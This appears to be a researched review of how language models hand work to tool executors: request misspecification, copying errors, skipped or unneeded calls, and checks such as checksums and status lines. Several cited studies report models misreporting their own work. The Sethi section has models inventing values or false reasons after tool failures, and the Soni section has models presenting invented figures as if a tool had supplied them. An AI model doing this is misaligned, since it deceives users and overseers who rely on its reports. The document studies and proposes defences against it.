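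One question asks which types of action an agent performed in a simulated home, and how often, up to step 149 of a log whose 150 steps are numbered from 0. Qwen3-32B, reading the whole log by itself, got three of the eight counts right. With TallyMem, the model requested a count for each tool over steps 0 to 149. The executor returned 77 uses of "go", 49 of "look", 7 of "open", 5 each of "close" and "examine", 4 of "help", 2 of "take" and 1 of "move". These add up to 150, and the model repeated all eight correctly.

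### How much TallyMem gained

Yang and colleagues compared TallyMem with their Trajectory Memory system, which shows the model selected parts of the log and can do arithmetic only with the keyword counter. Qwen3-32B generated the final answers in the table.

| Test | Questions | Trajectory Memory | TallyMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled probe | 645 | 82.8% | 93.8% |
| Repository histories | 776 | 35.2% | 49.0% |
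| Full benchmark | 2,496 | 69.8% | 71.1% |

For the controlled probe, a script generated questions from 16 templates and computed the answers from the raw logs, so the correct set of events was known. Much of the 11-point gain came from questions whose wording did not trigger the keyword counter. When the executor counted the steps for each tool regardless of the question, accuracy was 89.9 percent. Having a model write a request for each question therefore added about 4 points over a fixed request.

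The repository histories record changes to software projects, and none of the 99 projects in the test had been used to develop the system. Two other models gained 12.8 and 13.9 points, about as much as Qwen3-32B. Exact counting was only one cause of these gains. The executor also covers every recorded change, whereas Trajectory Memory shows the model a limited amount of text. When Qwen3-32B used neither system and read as much of the history as would fit, it scored 39.2 percent, 9.8 points less than with TallyMem. On the counting questions, plain reading scored 52.5 percent and TallyMem 47.5, a difference small enough to be chance.

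The gain on the full benchmark is small because most of its questions do not require combining many events. TallyMem gave the model a computed result only if the requests matched more than 15 events in total, as they did for 212 questions. Accuracy on those rose from 43.9 to 59.4 percent. When Yang and colleagues supplied every result, including those for simpler questions, the system correctly answered 79 questions that Trajectory Memory had missed but missed 63 that Trajectory Memory had answered correctly. A wrong request can mislead a model that would have found the answer by reading.

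They then replaced the model's requests on the probe with correct ones they had written for each template, keeping the same executor and the same model for the final answer. Accuracy was 99.2 percent on the 15 templates whose events the ledger records, compared with about 97.5 percent for the model's own requests on the same 15, calculated from the published numbers. TallyMem's 93.8 percent is not directly comparable because it covers all 16 templates.

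The remaining template is for questions about how many commands ended with a non-zero exit code, which usually means the command failed. The ledger has no field for exit codes, so the nearest available filter selects commands marked as failures. But a text search that finds nothing also returns a non-zero code, and it may be marked as a success in the ledger. Even with the best request the language allowed, accuracy on this template was 22.2 percent.

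### Drawer 1 and drawer 10

Yang and colleagues also examined TallyMem's errors on 630 benchmark questions that involve combining events. In 148 of the wrong answers, the model had received a computed result.

| Source of the error | Answers |
|---|---|
| Request does not express what the question asks | 51 |
| Wrong information in the ledger | 21 |
| Model's final answer, despite sufficient evidence | 21 |
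| Part of the question that the result did not cover | 11 |
| Answer agrees with the log, but the reference or the judge is wrong | 42 |
| Unclear | 2 |

None of the errors came from the executor. Misspecification accounts for 51 of 104 errors, or 49 percent, if the last two rows are excluded. One person assigned the labels, following a procedure fixed in advance.

In 36 of the 51 cases, the request selected the wrong events. A filter for "drawer 1" also selects "drawer 10", because the executor looks for the term anywhere in the field. If an agent opened drawer 1 three times and drawer 10 twice, the count would be 5 instead of 3. Requiring that no digit follow the term would fix this particular mistake.

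Such a rule would not help when the model misidentifies which events to count. One template in the probe is for questions about how often an agent modified a file, and it lists the commands to include: create, replace and insert. In 21 of 36 requests, the model also included "view", which only displays the file. With correct requests, accuracy on this template rose from 75.0 to 97.2 percent.

Four other models answered the same questions with the same computed results. They were right on 39.3 percent of the questions where Qwen3-32B had misused good evidence, but on only 18.1 percent of those where the request was wrong. A model that is better at interpreting results can sometimes detect that one doesn't fit the question, but a wrong request usually leads it to a wrong answer too.

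### Choices that the question leaves open

In 26 of the 51 misspecified requests, Yang and colleagues judged the model's reading of the question defensible. "Between Step 6 and Step 9" may or may not include Steps 6 and 9. A question about which containers an agent "interacted with" may cover every container it looked at, or only those it opened and closed. Such a request is wrong in the sense that it differs from what the writer of the reference answer intended.

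Requests are especially likely to leave boundaries unspecified. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined formal specifications that AI systems wrote for the proof checker Lean from descriptions in ordinary language. Where a generated specification and the reference specification reflected different choices, the most common difference, in 73 of 142 cases, was which inputs to allow at the edge of the permitted range.

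A person would often ask which reading is intended. In *Asking but Missing*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do. They gave twelve models questions about databases, such as which districts had the most withdrawals, which could mean the largest number or the largest total amount. Before writing a program, each model listed points as unclear, and another model that could see the reference program answered in plain language.

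The answers helped all twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 72.4 to 81.7 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 37.9 to 66.4 percent. Hu and colleagues studied the remaining errors of four models in detail. These models still failed most often because of a choice they had not asked about, which accounted for 38.6 percent of Qwen3-Max's errors and 72.2 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In one pattern, a model asked how to break ties and handle missing values but not which quantity to rank by.

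The models were least reliable at asking about choices for which the question gave no clue. On the questions they got wrong, they raised 52.5 percent of those choices and 79.5 percent of the others. These percentages are approximate because an AI model assigned the labels and the reference program decided what counted as correct. The prompt also listed the kinds of choice to look for, and the three models tested without that list scored 10 to 18 points lower.

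Writing the definitions down in advance is another way to settle these choices. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave three models 100 questions about a retail database, with and without a short document that defined terms such as "sales" and "region". With the document, accuracy rose by 17 to 23 percentage points, to about 68 percent for all three models. Both authors work for Cube, a company that sells software for storing such definitions, so they had an interest in this result.

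### More freedom and more attempts

TallyMem's six operations are restrictive, so a language model might do better if it could write any program. PAL worked this way in 2022, but Gao and colleagues mainly compared it with chain of thought. Yang and colleagues compared free-form Python with a fixed set of operations. The programs could use both the ledger and the full text of the log.

| Method | 630 benchmark questions | Controlled probe |
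|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Memory | 61.9% | 82.8% |
| Free-form Python | 62.1% | 86.2% |
| TallyMem | 66.0% | 93.8% |

On the benchmark questions, 62 programs worked after one attempt at repair and only 5 still failed to run, so most of the difference must have come from what the programs computed.

The 36 Python programs the model wrote could have read the exit codes from the log, but none did. Instead, 24 searched the short quotations in the ledger, and 12 counted the steps marked as failures, as TallyMem's requests had done. Accuracy was 19.4 percent, compared with 30.6 percent for TallyMem. The comparison included only Qwen3-32B, and a model that is better at programming might make better use of Python.

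Yang and colleagues also had the model write five requests for each question and kept a result only if at least three of them agreed on it. This gave 414 correct answers out of 630, compared with 416 for a single request.

Whether voting helps depends on how often the model chooses the wrong reading. Suppose each request is wrong independently with probability q. If q is 0.2, at least three of five requests are wrong about 6 percent of the time, so voting reduces errors. If q is 0.8, the figure is 94 percent, so voting increases them. Arithmetic slips tend to have a low q, but a model that misinterprets "view" as modifying a file will probably do so in most of its attempts.

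Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey, describe this with a formula from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance, the part of the error that changes from one attempt to the next, but not bias, the part that all attempts share. The formula is exact only for numerical answers with squared error, and Cai and colleagues present its use for choosing a remedy as a hypothesis. TallyMem's result fits the hypothesis, since the vote changed individual answers in both directions but left the total almost the same.

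A change to the instructions did slightly better. After reading the errors, Yang and colleagues added two general rules for writing requests, one of which limits questions about state changes to steps that recorded a change. Correct answers rose from 416 to 423 overall, and from 4 to 12 out of 26 on one recurring question about containers. Because Yang and colleagues chose the rules after seeing these questions, the gain on new ones could be smaller.

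### Checking a request

TallyMem returns its filter and the matching step numbers along with the count, which makes the drawer mistake easy to trace. Someone who looks up the five steps will find drawer 10 in two of them and can see from the filter why those two were counted. If TallyMem returned only the answer 5, they would have to redo the count to check it.

In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the value of visible requests on a larger scale. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each translated 405 business questions, such as what would happen to customer losses if complaints fell by half, into requests in a fixed format with named fields for the goal, the constraints and the part of the data to use. Of the 1,215 requests, 578 were wrong, and 520 of those still ran and produced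 a plausible display.

Models still misunderstood questions when using the fixed format, but it made their errors easier to find and correct. People could trace each error to a field, such as a goal set to "minimise" instead of "maximise". Prompts written for each kind of error then raised the share of correct requests from 52 to 80 percent. Gathani and colleagues recommend leaving error detection to people, because models asked whether a request contained an error were right only about 64 percent of the time.

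Checking the selected items reveals extra ones more easily than missing ones. If a search for drawer 1 also returns steps about drawer 10, a person reading the list can see that they do not belong. But if the log sometimes calls drawer 1 "the top drawer", those steps will not be in the list. To find them, the reader has to notice that the filter is too narrow and search the log again with other words.

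## Values altered on the way in, results misused on the way out

After a language model has chosen the right operation and the right items, it usually still has to write those items out as arguments and then use the result. The executor cannot fix a mistake in either step. The model may also skip the call altogether.

### Retyping a list as arguments

To write `count(Walsall; Oxford United; Portsmouth)`, a model has to copy three names from an earlier answer, one token at a time. Models often drop items when they rewrite a list in sorted order, and they can also drop items when they only have to copy it.

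Dai and Fan tested copying by itself. They gave two models the rows of a's from their counting experiment and required them to call a tool, `record_sequence`, with an exact copy of each row as its argument. A program then compared the number of items in the argument with the number in the prompt.

| Counting capacity | Exact copies up to | Ratio | Error beyond that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 items | 420 items | 1.2 | Whole blocks missing, leaving the copy 50 to 200 items short |
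| 89 items | 448 items | 5.0 | Duplicated items |

(The two capacities match those of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.)

If these models retyped the row into a program that counts it, the first could get correct counts up to 420 items instead of 352, and the second up to about 448 instead of 89. Past those lengths, the program would count an incorrect copy without reporting an error, because a row with 100 letters missing is still valid input.

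### How a model loses its place

Rows of identical letters are an extreme case, but models also have trouble with more varied data. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on two tasks. In the first, the models had to copy strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols that used only two different symbols. In the second, they had to turn 200 to 500 measurements from simulated physics experiments into a Python list, which is close to what a model does when it fills in the arguments of a tool call.

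A copy counted as correct only if every item was right. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Their accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50 percent. Gemini ran at a low reasoning setting, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran with reasoning off, so these three may score higher with more reasoning.

Wen and colleagues describe two ways a model can copy text. It can copy by position, writing the k-th symbol of the original as the k-th symbol of the copy. It can also copy by context, searching the original for the last few symbols it has written and then writing whatever follows them there.

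Copying by context works for most prose, because long phrases seldom repeat. It fails on a string like 01100111. After writing "011", the model finds two matches in the original, one followed by 0 and the other by 1. Copying by position avoids this problem but is harder for a transformer to learn, because the distance between a symbol and its copy changes with the length of the string.

Wen and colleagues think that current models mix the two methods. To test the effect of repetition, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters until the string was 1,000 letters long, then changed some letters at random. All three models in this test copied less accurately when more of the repeated blocks were intact. They also trained a small transformer to copy, and its attention patterns showed traces of both methods. They did not look inside the commercial models, so their explanation for those models is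 based on the pattern of errors.

The lists of measurements were deliberately repetitive, each cycling through 2 to 10 values. A model would probably do better on a column of attendance figures, where few numbers recur. A log in which the same command appears fifty times is more like the lists in the test.

A different way of marking positions helps models copy long strings. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column, so that the original and its copy line up as two rows of a table. They trained one version of a 1.4-billion-parameter model this way and another with standard positions, then trained both further on copying. On strings about four times as long as those in the copying examples, the version with rows and columns copied 92 percent correctly and the standard version none. But developers have to build this in when they first train a model.

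### Checking each copied token against the source

CopyGen, a method Zhang, Gao and colleagues describe in *When Copying Is Hard* (October 2026), adds three small networks to an existing language model without changing the model itself. The method controls when copying starts, how far it goes and where it stops.

It first looks for the longest stretch at the end of the model's output that also occurs in the source text. If this stretch has at least five tokens, the first network decides whether to start copying. The second proposes how many tokens to copy. The method then goes through the proposed tokens in order and calculates for each one

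margin = (score of the source token) − (score of the best alternative) + b.

The model itself assigns the scores to candidates for the next token, and the third network supplies the correction b. CopyGen accepts tokens while the margin is positive. In one example, a model copying a random key wrote a lower-case p where the source had a capital P. The capital had scored slightly below the lower-case letter, and the correction raised it above.

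The table gives the percentage of outputs that matched the reference exactly. The first two columns are averages for three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Text to copy | Small models | With CopyGen | DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 13.7 | 23.6 | 56.0 |
| Passages from scientific articles | 62.3 | 86.4 | 77.2 |
| Program code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
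| Random keys | 54.5 | 88.4 | 99.2 |
| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 82.5 |

These scores also depend on finding where a passage begins and ends. The contract task was especially strict because a model had to put several clauses into a structured format and keep every line break. Ordinary further training on the tasks helped more than CopyGen did, raising the small models' average to 91.3 percent. Using both raised it to 95.2 percent.

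CopyGen needs access to the model's internal state and token scores, so, like grammar-constrained decoding, it is hard to use with models offered over the internet. It also finds its place by matching the output so far. In a row of a's, almost every position matches, so the method may not stop at the right point. Zhang and colleagues did not test such rows.

### Passing a reference

A model doesn't need to retype a list that a program has already stored. Using references like those of Patel and colleagues, it can write `count(#2)`, and the program fetches the list stored as answer 2. Dai and Fan point out that a reference avoids copying errors by construction, though they did not measure the benefit.

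If the model passes a reference to a stored list instead of copying out the items, they can't be dropped, repeated or altered on the way to the executor. The model can still choose the wrong list, and the list may already have been wrong when the program stored it.

The model also has to write out some data once before it can pass that data by reference. A program can read a spreadsheet directly, but the first-half field goals in a match report appear only as phrases scattered through the text, so the model has to list them first. References then save it from copying that list again. In the example about home and away opponents, references would remove the copying from all three executor steps, but the model would still have to write out the clubs in the two reading steps.

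### Calls that the model skips

An executor can't help if the model answers without calling it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often this happens on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needed a tool for 750 tasks and should have answered the other 250 directly. Each tool returned a value different from what a model would probably remember, so an answer from memory would be easy to spot.

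A fixed set of rules and two AI judges each labelled every response, and the majority label was used. The table shows six of the 19 models in the main comparison. The first four columns are percentages of the tasks that needed a tool, and the last column is a percentage of the tasks that did not.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Made an unneeded call |
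|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Skipping a needed tool call was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Even Grok-4.3, which had the best score, skipped nearly 12 percent of the calls it needed. Soni counts a call as skipped if no valid call ran, so the figure includes malformed attempts. The tools looked up facts such as share prices and drug information, so models may skip a calculator more or less often.

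Two other models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, made no valid tool calls on the tasks that needed one. But several of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. Someone reading only the answer would assume the tool had supplied them. Soni left both models out of the main comparison, partly because the software that reads tool calls may have missed some of Mistral's.

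### Calls that nobody needed

The two Llama models also called tools on most of the questions they should have answered directly, and still skipped more than a fifth of the calls they needed. Model size does not explain the unneeded calls, since Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B and made none.

In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) found that certain words can trigger unneeded tool calls. The study tested two small Spanish-language models for cybersecurity work, with about 0.7 and 1.1 billion parameters. Some prompts mentioned a shell command or the catalogue number of a known software flaw but did not require a tool. The smaller model answered only 9 percent of these without a call, and the larger one, after extra training in tool use, answered 17 percent. A model that reacts to keywords in this way might send a question to an executor because it contains the words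 "how many", even if the passage already states the total.

An unneeded call always costs time. It can also cost accuracy, as it sometimes did when TallyMem supplied computed results for simple questions.

### Results that the model ignores

After a program returns a result, the model can still write a different one. In Soni's benchmark this was rare for most models, but the rate varied by subject. Excluding the two Llama models, the rules alone flagged a median of 12.2 percent of finance answers for ignoring the result, compared with 0.7 percent in cybersecurity. The finance rate may be higher because models remember share prices and company valuations from training and sometimes use those instead of the returned figures.

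A model is unlikely to have memorized a conflicting answer to 55,893 − 48,341. Models may therefore ignore arithmetic results less often than financial ones, but Soni did not test arithmetic separately.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

A model is more likely to invent a value when a tool has failed to supply one. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues studied this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) by asking for facts from fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a product's stock level. They forced the model to call a tool and made every result unusable.

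A *signalled* failure returns an explicit error status, while an *unsignalled* failure returns the status "ok" with a missing or useless value. Sethi and colleagues count a response as dishonest if it presents a value the result cannot support or gives a made-up reason for not answering, such as a policy against revealing balances.

The table shows the percentage of dishonest responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 86 requests for each kind of failure. The neutral prompt contained no instructions about tool results. The other prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, as a company's prompt might.

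| What the tool returned | Signalled? | Neutral prompt | "Use the tool's value" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | Yes | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | Yes | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | No | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Corrupted characters | No | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Outdated or expired data | No | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Data without the required field | No | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Empty result | No | 5.8 | 8.1 |
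| Result cut off before the value | No | 8.1 | 3.5 |

With the second prompt, none of the 172 responses to signalled failures was dishonest, compared with 18.8 percent of those to unsignalled ones. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the signal accounts for nearly all of the difference, but their design doesn't fully separate the effect of the signal from that of the result's content. Redacted and corrupted results, which put something where the value should be, had the highest rates of dishonest responses. Empty results, which leave nothing to repeat, had a rate much closer to that of signalled errors. A cleaner test would return the same empty result twice, once marked "ok" and once marked "error".

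All four models in the study were fairly small, so the rates may be lower for the leading models of late 2026. The rates also apply only after a tool has failed. If 2 percent of hand-offs returned an empty result and the model's answer was dishonest in 8.1 percent of those cases, the problem would affect about one hand-off in 600. Skipped calls would then cause errors far more often.

### An empty value becomes nine yards

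An invented example shows how such an error could spread through a chain of sub-questions. A user asks how much longer Matt Bryant's 42-yard field goal was than the other team's longest. The reading step for the other team has found no field goals and stored an empty list as answer 2. The model correctly requests `max(#2)`. An empty list has no maximum, but the executor returns this:

```
{"status": "ok", "data": null}
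```

The model needs a second number for its subtraction, so it takes 33 from another kick in the report and writes `diff(42; 33)`. The executor returns 9, and the model answers "9 yards". Both calls have the status "ok" and the subtraction is correct, but the 33 did not come from the executor.

A better executor would return an error that names the problem:

```
{"status": "error", "type": "empty_list",
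 "message": "max needs at least one value"}
```

The system could then repeat the reading step or tell the user that it had found no field goals for the other team. Requiring the model to refer to the result of the maximum, as in `diff(42; #3)`, would also have exposed the problem, because the program would have found no value at #3 and stopped.

### Checks at the two crossings

Ordinary code can detect most of these faults, but researchers have measured the effect of only some of the checks.

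| Fault | Check | Has anyone measured its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or repeated items | Compare item totals | Only as a way to find errors |
| Altered or reordered values | Compare checksums | Not in these experiments |
| Skipped call, or an answer styled as a tool result | Read the call log | Only as a way to find errors |
| Unneeded call | Read the call log | Only as a way to find errors |
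| Ignored result | Look for the returned value in the answer | Only as a way to find errors |
| Invented value after an unusable result | Return a typed error | No, only predicted |
| Invented value after an unusable result | Require a status line | Yes |

**Item totals and checksums.** An item total catches a dropped or repeated item, unless one of each cancels out. A *checksum* is a number calculated from all the data, which nearly always changes if the data does. A simple version multiplies each value by its position and adds the results. For field goals of 20, 24 and 53 yards it gives

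1 × 20 + 2 × 24 + 3 × 53 = 227.

If the model retypes them as 20, 25 and 52, the count is still three and the sum is still 97, but the checksum changes to 226. Standard checksums are much harder to match by accident.

Both checks need the original list, and a program that has the original could normally pass it directly to the executor, so the checks are most useful with a tool that accepts only written-out values.

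A call log shows for certain whether a call ran, but not whether the question needed one. Soni knew that only because each task came with a label. In a system like Successive Prompting, a developer could search the log for sub-questions that contain words such as "difference" or "how many" but have no executor result.

A check for tool use has to look for the call itself, because a model can name a tool without calling it. Santillana compared two ways of scoring the same pair of small models, before the larger one had its extra training. A keyword test scored them almost equally on tool use, at 0.66 and 0.65. A stricter test required a well-formed call, and the smaller model produced one in all six examples, while the larger model never did. The keyword test had given the larger model credit for mentioning tools in its prose.

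Soni's rules search the answer for the value that the tool returned. They can reject a correct answer that expresses the value differently, which is one reason for adding the AI judges. Across the 19 models, average correct tool use was 71.1 percent by the rules alone and 75.0 percent by majority vote. The check also fails when the returned value doesn't belong in the answer, as when the executor returns 42 and the right answer is "Matt Bryant". For purely numerical answers, the system could insert the executor's number directly, so that the model never has to retype it.

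A *typed error* names the kind of failure in a fixed format, like `empty_list` in the example. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting unsignalled failures into signalled ones before the model sees them. Their results suggest this would probably help, but they have not tested it. The program must also be able to recognise the failure. It can easily detect an empty value or a missing field, but not an outdated balance that looks like any other balance.

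Sethi and colleagues tested an instruction that requires the model to state, before it answers, whether the tool returned a usable value, by writing either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. This reduced dishonest responses from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. Of the 688 requests, 92 got a better response and one got a worse one. An instruction to check the tool's result that didn't specify how to report failure reduced the rate only to 6.5 percent.

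A program can also read the line easily. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its response was an honest report more than 99 percent of the time, but when it left the line out, it invented a value in nearly half the cases.

The instruction was less effective in the longer prompts of three widely used agent frameworks, which are software kits for building systems around language models. In one, CrewAI, the rate fell from 28.3 to 6.1 percent. Every tool result in the study was unusable, so the figures do not measure how often the status line would lead a model to reject a usable one.
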